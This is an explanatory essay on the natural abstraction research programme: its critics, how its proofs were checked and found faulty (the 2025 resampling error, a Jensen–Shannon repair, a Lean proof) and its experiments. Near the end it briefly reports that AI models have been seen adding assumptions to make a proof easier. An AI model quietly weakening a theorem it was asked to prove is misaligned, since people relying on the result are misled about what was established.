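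A commenter thought that even this was probably the wrong theory. Its basic version describes a learner that in effect tries every possible setting, while real networks improve by small steps from their current settings. Suppose a solution has 1,000 pieces that are useless until they are all in place. The commenter roughly estimated that the learning time would grow exponentially with all 1,000, but only with 50 if the network could build the solution from useful chunks of at most 50 pieces. The commenter had not worked this out properly or tested it, but the general point seems right. Two minds could see the same world and learn different concepts because each could reach only some concepts by small steps.

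So far, learning theory has changed the programme's list of tools but not its published results.

### The 2025 plan and its critics

The commenter who complained in the 2025 discussion that Wentworth and Lorell were behind their own 2024 estimate blamed their method. The criticism was borrowed from Francis Bacon, who warned scientists against jumping from a few particular cases to the most general laws. The commenter thought Wentworth and Lorell had gone straight from a handful of examples to a theory of all abstraction, and so had treated a particular solid object, such as one tree, and a general category, such as trees, as the same kind of thing. People who study the meaning of language learn to separate these at the very start. The commenter recommended studying particular words in detail and generalising slowly.

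The definition covers both cases. One tree's shape can be a natural latent between observations of it at different times, and the general features of trees can be a natural latent between different trees. Whether this is a strength or a weakness depends on whether the theory makes predictions that specialists' theories don't, since a general theory often omits differences that matter to specialists.

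This reader also thought that love, humour and probably consciousness depend on how human minds are built, so an AI system with a different design might not find them natural. This objection goes further than the 2021 one about justice, because it would hold even if the hypothesis were true for trees and gears.

Another commenter agreed with the criticism of the method and compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy. They guessed that some 10,000 people in history had advanced our understanding of concepts at least as much as Wentworth and Lorell. The first critic strongly disagreed and ranked Wentworth third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment.

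Readers also argued about the last step of the plan, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search. It involves finding the part of an AI system that makes plans and pointing it at a suitable concept inside the same system. One commenter doubted that minds have a single place where someone could insert a goal. They asked how anyone could edit a person to make them prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life there.

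Someone else replied that people can readily work out what they would do if they had different goals, and that the resulting plans aren't much worse than their usual ones. This suggests that the ability to plan is fairly separate from any particular goal. The sceptic accepted that an edit might work briefly, but thought making it last would be much harder. The sceptic imagined a person alone on an island for 50 years, edited to keep working on one hard maths problem, who would sooner or later ask why they were bothering with it. After thinking for a few hours, the sceptic became "somewhat more optimistic" about the idea, but still thought it looked very difficult.

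One of the plan's open questions is why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by wires. Wentworth and Lorell hoped the answer would reveal something about natural abstraction. A reader suggested that people draw such diagrams because they can't follow many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because the diagram would need a vast number of arrows. If so, the diagrams' popularity is evidence about human limitations, and a mind with a better memory might not use them.

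As of June 2026, these comments contained no recognisable reply from Wentworth or Lorell, though Wentworth had answered a similar question about progress the year before. No later post by either of them appears to address the objections about method or about love and humour.

### Silent readers

These critics were unusual in responding at all. As Wentworth had warned newcomers, experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising. An author can't tell whether such a reader found a fatal flaw, lost interest after two paragraphs or never opened the post.

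A researcher's silence is weak evidence of what they think of a post. Suppose they comment on 10% of the posts they find promising and 5% of those they think misguided. They stay silent on 90% and 95% respectively, so their silence raises the odds that they think a post is misguided by only about 6%. Even if ten such readers stay silent, the odds don't quite double.

The readers who do respond are also a biased sample. Soares persevered because he shared Wentworth's hope. Someone who thought the approach was hopeless would have had less reason to spend 36 hours on it, so the strongest sceptics were probably the least likely to respond.

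Good criticism took a lot of work, even for a willing expert. Soares wrote that much of the effort goes into reducing a grand claim to a small example that someone can check, and that he hadn't seen anyone else do this with Wentworth's claims. In the comments on his review, one reader complained that informal results in alignment can go unexamined for months. Another observed that researchers in the field mostly work on their own agendas, and was glad to see an established researcher study someone else's.

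Readers who knew Wentworth personally could get a more accurate picture than the posts gave. One commenter asked him about his progress every month or two and had always understood that the mathematics was tentative, so they didn't feel misled. Soares replied that Wentworth had given him similar warnings but had still oversold the results.

A supervisor or close colleague in a lab team would have had to respond, because reading the work would be part of their job. They might also have noticed within weeks that Wentworth was confusing a small quantity with a small summary of the evidence about it. Wentworth learned of this confusion in an online chat with Soares, who had no obligation to study the work. Lorell has since become Wentworth's regular colleague, but is committed to the same agenda.

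A supervisor could also have insisted on an answer, for example by asking Wentworth to work through the concept of justice before he proved another theorem about gases, or to study learning in 2021 instead of listing it as a tool in 2025. Forum commenters can only suggest such things, and the author can move on without responding.

But a supervisor with that power might have used it badly. In 2022 the main theorem worked only for infinite systems and the promised algorithms had not appeared, so a cautious manager could easily have moved Wentworth to another project before he developed natural latents. Soares didn't want him moved. Despite his complaints, he was enthusiastic on the whole about Wentworth's research directions and hoped the mathematics would be repaired.

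Funders have some of a supervisor's power, and Soares himself helped evaluate SFF's applications in 2025. But funders mostly decide once a year whether to pay for the work, which is a poor way to tell a researcher that the theorem they are working on this month addresses the wrong problem.

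## How the mathematics was checked without peer review

Nobody had to check Wentworth's proofs before he posted them, and readers could vote for a theorem without reading its proof. An error was found only if Wentworth noticed it or someone else chose to work through the mathematics. Two groups did this at length: Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who wrote the 2023 distillation, and Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who studied a proof that Wentworth and Lorell posted in August 2025.

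### The 2023 distillation

Jenner wrote most of *Natural Abstractions* and broke the hypothesis down into smaller claims. Chan wrote a formal proof of the Telephone theorem, and Lang wrote one for the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, the result about short summaries that Wentworth cited to Soares. The training programme MATS supported Lang's part during its winter 2022 round. The three sent Wentworth a draft before they published.

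Both theorems had been public for about 18 months with only Wentworth's proof sketches to support them. The sketches were fairly detailed and both theorems held up, though Lang left some technical conditions to clarify. Wentworth had written one of the theorems for networks in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and Lang extended it to networks whose links have no direction.

The results about redundant information had more serious problems. About 13 months after *Abstractions as Redundant Information* was posted, Wentworth told the three that his proof sketch for its first theorem was incorrect and that the theorem itself might be false.

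He also withdrew a result whose proof he had never posted, so readers couldn't have found the mistake in it. In the 2022 edition of *The Plan* he mentioned a supposed proof that, once you know a system's abstract summary, the probabilities of its details take the same convenient form as in Lang's theorem. The argument relied on the claim that if each part of a system depends directly on only a few others, this remains true after resampling, which means repeatedly redrawing one part given the rest. His proof of that step was wrong, and by March 2023 he thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false.

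The distillers also objected to Wentworth's claim that abstractability was "basically proven", because the theorems didn't cover the size of the summaries. Wentworth conceded in the comments that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time". He had assumed from his experience of physics that only a few quantities would stay constant over long distances, but he now doubted this was true in general.

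The distillers found no theorem showing that different minds learn the same abstractions, that abstractions form a discrete set, or that abstractions are small. They advised readers to judge these claims by examples and experiments. This may be the most useful result of the formal work, because a correct theorem can easily make a related claim look better supported than it is.

One of their objections was about how to divide a system into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are either both near +10 or both near −10, with small independent errors. If you describe the system by the two positions, you can work out which side the particles are on from either one, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre and the distance between the particles. You can then work out the side only from the centre, so the information is no longer redundant,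 although the particles haven't changed.

Wentworth answered that causes in our universe act locally, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide it up. You wouldn't normally choose variables that mix the states of several distant places. Jenner wasn't convinced, because the centre of a large group of particles mixes all their positions and still seems reasonable to track. The 2025 paper doesn't settle the question, since it assumes an agreed division.

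### The dispute over precision

The distillers thought Wentworth's posts should have become more precise once he had introduced an idea, mainly because vague claims are harder to criticize. If a theorem has five plausible readings, a critic has to refute all five, and the author can still say he meant a sixth. A precise claim can be refuted with one counterexample, and then everyone can ask whether a small change would fix it.

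Wentworth replied that formality helps only when you have the right definitions. He knew the theory would have to handle finite systems approximately, but he didn't know how. Full proofs about infinite systems would have required details he expected to throw away, so he wrote sketches at the level of precision he thought would carry over to the final theory.

He also thought academic habits were a poor guide, because universities reward researchers for making work easy to defend, even when that takes time away from finding out what is true. He wanted to find the right pieces quickly and worry about defensible proofs later. Helping critics find mistakes wasn't important to him where he already expected the formal details to change. He accepted part of the criticism, adding that "being both precise and readable at the same time is hard, man."

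Jenner agreed with some of this and admitted that parts of his own past papers were there only to make them defensible. But he thought that more precision would help Wentworth reach true results sooner, and that without it people can think about important problems for years and never produce a usable result. He also said that he hadn't realised Wentworth regarded his theorems as provisional, because the posts had given him the impression that much of the theoretical work was already done.

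Later events gave each of them some support. Two months after Chan's proof of the Telephone theorem appeared, Wentworth proposed replacing the theorem as the foundation of the programme, and by then he was unsure whether the theorem Lang had proved was relevant. If he had written both proofs himself in 2021, he would have spent weeks on mathematics that he soon stopped using. On the other hand, Soares had to build small examples to discover that the resampling theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, which he could have read in the first line of a precise statement.

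The two sides also disagreed about who should formalise the mathematics. The distillers pointed out that the mathematician whom Wentworth had hoped for in 2022 had never appeared. They did not object to dividing the work between people who have ideas and people who formalise them, and they cited the invention of the transistor as a successful example. But an independent researcher can't assign the formalising to anyone, so someone has to agree to do it.

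One of the distillation's three authors later reviewed it for LessWrong's annual vote. He stood by its criticisms but was unsure how useful the post had been. He had partly wanted to correct the rosy view that some newcomers had of the programme's progress. He regretted that the post had tried to cover everything and had not made clear how much more optimistic Wentworth was than its authors.

### What other fields already knew

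The distillers' other complaint about method was that Wentworth engaged too little with existing research. For years, researchers had been comparing neural networks to see whether they learn the same features. An author who explains how his ideas relate to such work can use its evidence and help specialists quickly see which parts are new.

Wentworth himself had noted that his resampling procedure is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method for drawing random samples from a complicated distribution. Statisticians want the samples to stop depending on the starting point quickly. Wentworth was interested in the information about the starting point that is never lost. Statisticians' results on when this dependence fades slowly should therefore be relevant to redundant information, although the distillers described this link only informally.

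The field of partial information decomposition also studies what several variables jointly reveal about a target. It separates the information each variable carries alone, the information they share, and the information that appears only when they are combined. Researchers had listed properties that a good measure of the shared part should have, then proved that no measure could have them all. A result like this can spare a newcomer months of searching for something that cannot exist.

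Wentworth set this research aside because it deals with small systems, which was a fair reason in early 2023. But the central theorem of the 2025 paper is often easiest to use with only two observed variables. The paper avoids the impossibility result by setting conditions that many pairs of variables don't meet. A sentence or two about this would have helped specialists.

### The theorem of August 2025

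From the end of 2023, the definitions were precise enough that a single example could settle a question. Wentworth and Lorell gave such an example themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), which showed that a very small change in an agent's beliefs can spoil a natural latent. The earlier case of Bob, who suspects that a backup file might be junk, has the same problem.

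Their most important open question was about the two definitions of redundancy. Under the weaker definition, from 2023, once you know one variable, you learn almost nothing more about the latent from the other. They call a natural latent stochastic if it meets this definition and deterministic if it meets the current, stricter one. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors that are not much larger.

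The conjecture mattered because the strict definition gives much simpler theorems. But real minds often hold uncertain concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell worried that simply requiring determinism would assume those concepts away. In April 2025 they offered their $500 bounty for a proof. They would accept an error two or three times as large, but would have to judge whether to accept anything much larger.

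They spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. On 22 August they posted *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (the symbol ∃ means "there exists"), announced that they had a proof, and closed the bounty. They expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward". The post reached 127 points, and several readers congratulated them. Another reader posted a summary written for a friend, but had read only the introductory recap.

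### The false step

The proof relied on a result from another recent post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Resampling draws a new value for a stochastic latent from its probability distribution given only one of the two variables. The new latent satisfies one of the two redundancy conditions exactly, because it was drawn using that variable alone. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that its error on the other condition would be at most a small multiple of the original errors.

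An example shows why this is false. Suppose a building has a fire on one day in a million. A camera always shows whether there is a fire. An alarm always sounds during a fire, but also gives a false alarm on one day in a million. The latent is whether there is a fire.

If you know what the camera shows, the alarm adds no information about the latent. If you know only whether the alarm sounded, the camera adds one bit on the two days in a million when it did. That averages two millionths of a bit per day, so this is a very good stochastic natural latent.

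Suppose a guard keeps a log and can hear the alarm but can't see the camera. When the alarm sounds, a fire and a false alarm are equally likely, so he tosses a coin to decide whether to write "fire". His log entry is the resampled latent. Once you know whether the alarm sounded, the camera doesn't help you predict the log entry, as intended.

The problem arises when you start from the camera. If it shows no fire, you would put the chance of a "fire" entry at about one in two million. If you then hear the alarm, the chance rises to one in two. On average, the alarm adds about ten millionths of a bit of information, five times the original error. If fires and false alarms each happen on only one day in a trillion, the factor rises from five to ten, and it grows without limit as they become rarer.

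Gillen and Harwood's own counterexamples were more complicated, but also put nearly all the probability on one outcome. In the first one they reported, resampling made the error more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. Lorell then helped strengthen the examples until this ratio had no upper limit.

They also found the faulty line, where the proof replaced the exact error with a simpler approximation that is accurate only when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1. Wentworth and Lorell thought they could guarantee this by scaling the probabilities down until the difference between them was tiny. But scaling doesn't change the ratio. If you divide 1% and 4% by a thousand, the second is still four times the first.

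### How Gillen and Harwood found it

*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) began as a project with Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. The plan was to practice proofs about natural latents and try for the bounty. Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty just before work started, so the project became a study of the published proof and an attempt to improve its bound.

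They found the flaw in about 20 hours and took several more days to be sure of it. One of them spent a full day looking for a bug in his code because he was convinced that the counterexample came from rounding errors. They then switched to software that can calculate to any precision and found a bug in that too.

Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar numerical counterexamples before they posted the proof and had also wrongly put them down to rounding, so they already had the evidence in August. Gillen and Harwood made the same mistake at first, but they had reason to keep looking because they had just gone through the proof carefully and needed to know whether a better bound was possible.

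They reported the problem in mid-October in a comment under the resampling post. Wentworth and Lorell set aside the day to investigate and posted their progress below the comment. At first they thought the flaw might not be fatal, because the problematic term might still shrink for another reason. After checking the calculations, they agreed that the proof had failed. Soon they were more than 80% confident that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

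In later updates, they proposed a new conjecture that might rescue the theorem, disproved its most general form with a numerical test, and proved one special case with help from an AI model. Few journals would print a correction in which the authors changed their view this often, but the updates let readers see exactly which ideas had already failed.

The error did less damage than Wentworth and Lorell first feared. The 2025 paper *Natural Latents*, which appeared two weeks after the faulty proof, assumes the strict definition from the start and never uses the resampling result in its own proofs, so its theorems remained correct. But they had planned to rewrite the paper around the strict definition because they believed they had proved that little would be lost, and from October they no longer had a proof of that.

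### A repair with a different measure

On 31 October Lorell posted a partial repair, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. He kept the resampling procedure but measured its error differently.

The original proof used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually shortened to KL. For two sets of probabilities U and V, it is

KL(U‖V) = the average of log₂(U/V), taken over outcomes drawn from U.

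This becomes very large if V assigns a tiny probability to something that happens fairly often under U. In the guard's log example, someone who sees only the camera gives a "fire" entry almost no chance, but the guard writes one after half of all false alarms.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JS, compares U and V with their average instead:

JS(U, V) = ½ KL(U‖A) + ½ KL(V‖A), where A = (U + V)/2.

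The average is always at least half of U, so the logarithm never exceeds one bit, however rare the outcome is under V. By this measure, the error in the fire example is about 0.62 millionths of a bit before resampling and 0.56 millionths afterwards. Making fires rarer reduces both numbers but hardly changes their ratio.

The square root of JS also behaves like an ordinary distance, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. Lorell's proof uses a three-step detour. Let P be the original beliefs about the variables and the latent. Let Q be the same beliefs with the latent redrawn from X₁ alone, and let S be the same beliefs with the latent redrawn from X₂ alone. Let R be Q with its latent redrawn from X₂. The distance from Q to R measures how badly the new latent fails the second redundancy condition.

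Write ε₁ and ε₂ for the original errors on the two redundancy conditions. The distance from Q back to P is √ε₁, and the distance from P to S is √ε₂. To get from S to R, notice that they come from P and Q by the same redrawing step. Redrawing can't move two sets of beliefs further apart, so this distance is at most √ε₁. Adding the three steps gives

new redundancy error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

The bound for the fire example is about 2.5 millionths of a bit, above the actual 0.56 millionths. A similar argument bounds the mediation error, which the earlier post on resampling had not covered. Lorell also tested the bounds on small systems, at random and with a program that searched for the worst case, and found no violation.

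This time at least one reader searched for counterexamples, using a program he had asked an AI model to write, and found none. He admitted that he hadn't read the code or tried to understand the theorem deeply, so his search adds little to Lorell's own tests.

After the repair, Lorell didn't know whether to change all the programme's other proofs that use KL, as most of them do. One reader defended KL because it measures the extra loss from predicting the world with the wrong probabilities, which a real mind would want to keep low. JS seems to have been chosen mainly because it made the proof work. The later steps of the August theorem still needed KL, so the theorem remained unproven.

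### From a failed proof to a machine-checked one

Gillen and Harwood kept looking for a proof and thought the conjecture was true. For variables with two possible values, the largest factor they could find between the deterministic and stochastic errors was about 1.82. They ran tens of hours of automated searches, including some with three values per variable, and found no convincing case with a larger factor.

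Harwood showed that two simple deterministic latents are always available. One copies X₁ or X₂, and the other is constant. The copy works well if the variables are nearly identical, and the constant works well if they are nearly independent. The two researchers hoped to prove that a stochastic latent could never do much better than the best of these.

A reader's short comment showed that the approach the two researchers hoped to use couldn't work in general, which saved them from pursuing it. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of 2,000 random bits that have the same first 1,000 bits and are otherwise unrelated. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, but the copy and the constant each have an error of 1,000 bits. The distillers had this sort of help in mind when they asked for precise claims.

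In January 2026 Gillen and Harwood suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two. Seven months later, on 11 August, Lorell posted a new proof, which he had spent about a month producing with the help of AI models. He and the models wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

Under the theorem, the best deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Wentworth and Lorell had thought in 2025 that the factor was nine. With a factor of 1,771, a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic error below 17.7 bits, which is useless for a simple concept. Readers soon used their own AI models to lower the factor, and one got it down to 96, which reduces the guaranteed limit to just under one bit. Another reader reported a proof that the true factor is at least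 1.948, a little higher than earlier searches had suggested.

Lean greatly reduces the checking people have to do, but someone still has to make sure that the statement in the code is the one the author intended. One commenter had seen AI models add assumptions to make a proof easier. He had already written his own version of the conjecture in Lean, without AI, and he connected Lorell's proof to it. This is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but the proof doesn't help much with understanding the theorem. Lorell considered the proof unfit to present in ordinary prose and was still looking for a simpler one.

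### Who has to check, and when

The errors found between 2022 and 2025 had stood for very different lengths of time:

| Claim | Time until the problem became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| First theorem in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* | About 13 months | Wentworth told the distillers that his proof sketch was wrong |
| Abstractability is "basically proven" | About 13 months | The distillers objected and Wentworth agreed |
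| Proof mentioned in the 2022 edition of *The Plan* | Under 4 months | Wentworth told the distillers that it had failed |
| Resampling conserves redundancy | About 2 months | Gillen and Harwood found a counterexample |

The last error was probably found soonest because the claim was precise, the proof was complete, and a bounty had drawn attention to the problem. The $500 was tiny for months of work, and Gillen and Harwood never received it. But they learned from the bounty which question the programme's researchers most wanted answered, and that led them to the proof.

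At a journal, an editor asks a few specialists to read a paper before publication. They usually work unpaid and may take months, particularly over a long proof. If Wentworth and Lorell had submitted their paper in late August, the referees might well still have been reading it in mid-October, so the forum was at least as fast on this occasion. The referees might also have missed the flaw, since they don't always check every line or test a theorem numerically. However, a journal's editor has to find somebody to read the paper, while on the forum the 2022 theorem about redundant information waited more than a year for a close reader.

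A lab team could have caught the 2025 error before anyone announced a result. A manager could have asked a colleague to spend a week on the proof and to repeat the suspicious calculations with exact arithmetic. Going by Gillen and Harwood's experience, 20 hours would have been enough to find the flaw, though not to confirm it. That is little time compared with the four months Wentworth and Lorell had already spent. Lorell was a close colleague who could follow all the mathematics, but he was badly placed to check the proof independently because he had helped write it.

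Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body, paid for Harwood's share of the checking on the forum, and a training programme supported Lang's. Neither Wentworth's grants nor the forum's rules provided for a checker. An independent researcher could set aside some grant money to hire one before posting a result that later work will depend on. At $100 an hour, the 20 hours it took to find the flaw would have cost $2,000, four times the bounty for the proof.

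## Experiments: what was planned, what was run, and what staffed teams did

A correct theorem about natural latents doesn't show that the world contains many of them, or that minds use them. Wentworth has called the hypothesis an empirical claim from the start, and in April 2021 he set out a plan to test it. He has since published plans, theorems and a few remarks about small experiments, but no test of the kind he described. University and company teams have run experiments on parts of the same question by comparing trained neural networks and examining their internals.

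### The test plan of 2021

In the announcement of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth matched each of his three claims with a type of experiment.

To test abstractability, he would simulate something realistic in fairly fine detail and check whether a few numbers capture the information that matters far away. For example, you could run a simulated gearbox with a million atoms many times from different starting states, recording every atom in one gear and the motion of a wheel at the other end. You would then work out how many numbers about the gear you need to predict the wheel's motion as well as you could from all the gear's atoms. The gearbox passes if one or two are enough and fails if you need 100,000.

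The test of human-compatibility uses the same simulation to identify the numbers themselves. If the best one is the gear's angle, the calculation has found a concept that people already use, even though no one specified that concept in advance.

To test convergence, Wentworth planned to train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions he already knew, and then look for those abstractions inside the trained system. This needs a second tool to check whether a network has learned a particular abstraction. He planned to train different kinds of systems in different environments, build a theory that fitted the results, and design new tests for the theory.

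The final product would be a "thermometer for abstractions", a standard tool that takes in an environment and returns its abstractions in a standard format. The ultimate test of the hypothesis would be to run this tool on the real world and see whether people recognised the abstractions it returned. In the 2021 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth added that the thermometer was a useful engineering goal because it tied his theorising to something that had to work.

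Simulations are a sensible place to start because the experimenter knows every detail and can't blame a bad result on poor measurements. But "recognisable" was a vague standard for success. People often see familiar patterns in noise, so the standard is easy to meet unless someone decides in advance which concepts should appear. Wentworth did not do this in the announcement.

Commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested ways to make the plan more exact. John Maxwell pointed out that whether a summary is small is usually a matter of degree. Even if you know the energy, volume and number of particles of a gas, you could predict slightly better by checking for air currents in the box. He proposed measuring how much information about distant things each extra number adds, and looking for an "elbow" where the gains drop sharply. If the first number gives you 90% of what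 you could ever predict and the next adds 1%, the summary has one dimension for most purposes. Maxwell warned that an elbow might not exist. There would be none, for example, if each of a hundred numbers added 1%. His measure seems the right way to score the first experiment, since the result could be clearly against the hypothesis.

The reader who had brought up Polynesian navigators suggested testing people directly. He described a 2011 brain-imaging study by Shinkareva and colleagues, in which volunteers saw words for tools and dwellings and, separately, drawings of the same things. The researchers trained a program on the brain activity that the words produced in all but one of the volunteers, then used it to sort the remaining person's responses to the drawings into tools and dwellings. It did so reliably for 8 of the 12 people. The reader proposed placing a person's concepts and an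 AI system's concepts in one shared space to see whether the person's concept of "cat" could be used to find the machine's, a test that did not require a finished theory of abstraction.

### Why the first experiment didn't start

Wentworth's own tests did need some theory, or at least an algorithm. To relate a gear's atoms to a distant wheel by brute force, you have to average over every possible state of everything in between. With only 100 atoms in between, each with two possible states, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. A computer checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. One a thousand times faster could handle only ten more atoms in the same time.

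Storing the answer is also hard. In the September 2021 update of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gave the example of small patches of wood in two parts of a chair. If each patch has ten possible states, a full list of probabilities for 20 patches has 10²⁰ entries. He argued that a more compact method must exist, because human brains represent chairs with far less storage.

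By then Wentworth had a working demonstration for linear systems, but chaos had blocked his plan to extend it. He hoped that his two main theorems would give him another approach. The Telephone theorem suggested searching for quantities that stay equal from one place to the next, which means solving equations instead of computing enormous averages. This is still difficult, but much less so. The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem suggested a compact form for the probabilities. He combined the two into a guess at a general formula for abstractions, which he wanted to prove, turn into efficient algorithms, and test in fairly large simulations.

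In a comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader asked Wentworth what software and how much computing power he would use for the experiments. Wentworth promised to post that information "when the time comes".

| Date | What Wentworth expected or reported |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | He would work on the project for at least six months, starting with practical algorithms |
| September 2021 | He felt very close to a program that could extract the abstractions from a simulation |
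| December 2021 | He hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms in the first half of 2022 |
| December 2022 | The algorithms had not appeared, and he planned to write new ones based on a recent proof |
| March 2023 | He had found that the recent proof was wrong |

In the 2022 edition of *The Plan*, he described the move from theory to practice as "mildly slower than expected". That seems to understate the delay, since the milestone had felt very close more than a year earlier.

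In 2021 Wentworth predicted that most of the effort of understanding abstraction would go into getting the theory to work in practice, and that later applications would come much more easily once the first few succeeded. He compared this to transistors, where the first working device made many others possible. He reported spending less time than planned on both theory and practice in 2022 because of the workshops and training.

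### The experiments that were run

Besides the linear demonstration, Wentworth reported only the two attempts from 2022, a failed one in the Game of Life and a more successful one on an image-generating network. In a March 2023 reply to the three distillers, he added that he had run some fairly simple checks in summer 2022 on networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, using the idea of information at a distance. The image experiment was probably one of these checks.

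MNIST consists of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, and an ordinary laptop can train a network on them in minutes, so they are a sensible place to look for bugs in a method. But being able to move "any stuff in any natural way" in a picture of a 7 is weak evidence about whether a network has the concept of a tree. Without a published measurement, readers also can't tell whether a simpler method would have produced the same edits. An obvious comparison would be a standard statistical technique that finds the main ways the digits vary, such as their slant and thickness.

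The distillers found the lack of larger tests worrying. Almost two years had passed since the announcement and more than three since the work began, and Wentworth had originally developed the theory to run experiments. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether different networks learn the same concepts. They weren't sure Wentworth was much closer to a major test than in 2021.

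Wentworth liked the experiments they suggested but defended his priorities. He said he ran experiments when they would help him find the right answers, not to produce an impressive proof for other people. He said he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was easy to show to others. He was still working out the details, and for those it was hard to know whether an experiment would measure the right thing.

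This argument has some merit. If he had spent 2022 building a large test around the Telephone theorem, he would have measured a quantity that he replaced the following year. But an experiment can also expose a bad definition early. Every simulation is finite, so anyone who tried to apply the resampling theorem to one would quickly have noticed, as Soares did, that it covered only infinite systems.

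The argument also applies much better to the first two experiments than to the third. You need a definition of abstraction to extract abstractions from a gearbox, but you can learn whether two networks represent dogs similarly by comparing the networks directly.

### An image editor as a test

Because natural latents allowed for errors, Wentworth came to think the theory was ready for practical use, and he and Lorell decided to build a product. They expected users to show them where the theory worked badly, so that they could improve it and try again.

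Wentworth and Lorell chose an image editor. They planned to take a standard image-generating network, find natural latents among its internal variables, and let users change those. Other people had built similar tools, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better. An edit should then feel like moving a person's head, with the rest of the picture adjusting sensibly.

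They gave themselves little time and tried the easiest shortcut at every stage. This might have worked straight away, and if it didn't, they expected to learn something useful. After three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024, the editor worked poorly and they had learned very little. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake".

The shortcuts help explain why they learned so little. Suppose the editor relied on five of them, each with a 70% chance of being good enough. Even if the theory were right, all five would hold up only about 17% of the time. Failure was therefore likely either way and should hardly have changed anyone's opinion of the theory. If the editor was certain to fail when the theory was false, its failure would raise the odds against the theory by a factor of only 1.2.

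A successful editor would also have been imperfect evidence that the method worked with natural concepts, because users like tools that are quick and make attractive pictures. Wentworth and Lorell could have separated these explanations by showing people edits from their method and an older one, without saying which was which, and asking them to name what had changed.

They worked with pictures because they wanted to study patterns in the physical world. Text is already a human description of that world, so a relationship between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model may reveal little about actual humans and dogs. Several readers disagreed when Wentworth explained this at the end of 2024. One argued that text and images both depend on how the world is, so either should work for studying how networks learn. Another pointed out that photographs are messy, since each is a grid of coloured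 dots that shows a scene from one angle. Wentworth replied that the processing that recognises chairs in those dots is one of the main things researchers need to understand.

Wentworth's choice has another advantage for testing the hypothesis. Maxwell observed in 2021 that a system that predicts human writing has to learn the concepts behind the words. Finding "dog" in a language model is therefore weak evidence that dogs are a natural concept, because the model could have learned the concept from human writing. A network that has seen only pictures could not have learned it that way, although people still chose what to photograph.

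Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks of 2024 trying to apply natural latents to fluids. Engineers who simulate air or water often have to decide by hand which averages to track at each scale, and a good theory of abstraction might choose them automatically. Wentworth hoped the result would make existing simulators obsolete. Fluid simulation is an attractive test because researchers can measure whether a new simulator predicts the flow better for the same amount of computing, without having to judge whether a concept looks familiar. By the end of 2024 the attempt had produced nothing notable.

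By then they had started another project with an image generator, which Wentworth said they might write about later. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, he and Lorell didn't mention this project, the original editor or the fluid simulator. The editor seems to have ended as an unsuccessful prototype in early 2024, and Wentworth's short account is the main evidence that it existed.

The 2025 plan returns to the third experiment of 2021. Wentworth and Lorell proposed training a network on images or video of real physical systems, working out what information it represents and how, and repeating this with other network designs and data to see what stays the same. In 2021 Wentworth intended to use environments whose abstractions he already knew, so that he could check the results against them. The 2025 plan has no such check, because he and Lorell hope to discover the abstractions from the networks.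 They called this approach wide open and reported no results.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

Other researchers had already run comparisons of this kind. In one of the best known, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. The online survey of safety research lists their paper alongside Wentworth and Lorell's under *Natural Abstractions*.

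They first compared 78 image networks with different designs, training data and goals. The networks that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented pictures in similar ways, while weaker ones differed more from one another.

Their second test compared image networks with language models, using about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten others that an image network treated as most similar and the ten whose captions a language model treated as most similar, then counted how many pictures were on both lists. The lists from better language models overlapped more with those from the image networks, even though the language models had been trained only on text.

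The best score was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists. On average, the two lists shared between one and two items out of ten, roughly 16 times the overlap expected by chance. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether this was strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement. A perfect match was never possible, because captions leave out most of what is in a picture.

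*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a stronger result. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a piece of text, and two models normally give completely different lists for the same sentence. The researchers trained a translator between pairs of models without showing it the same text in both, so it had to learn the correspondence from the overall arrangement of each model's embeddings. In the best cases, the translated embedding had a similarity of 0.92 to the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match in direction and 0 means no relation. The translator could also match more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without a mistake.

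This is close to the shared space that the commenter imagined in 2021, with a second model in place of the person. The result would be hard to explain if the two models had organised their concepts in unrelated ways. But both had learned from human writing, so they could have inherited a common structure from us. The result therefore supports the hope that AI systems will share human concepts more than the claim that those concepts are natural.

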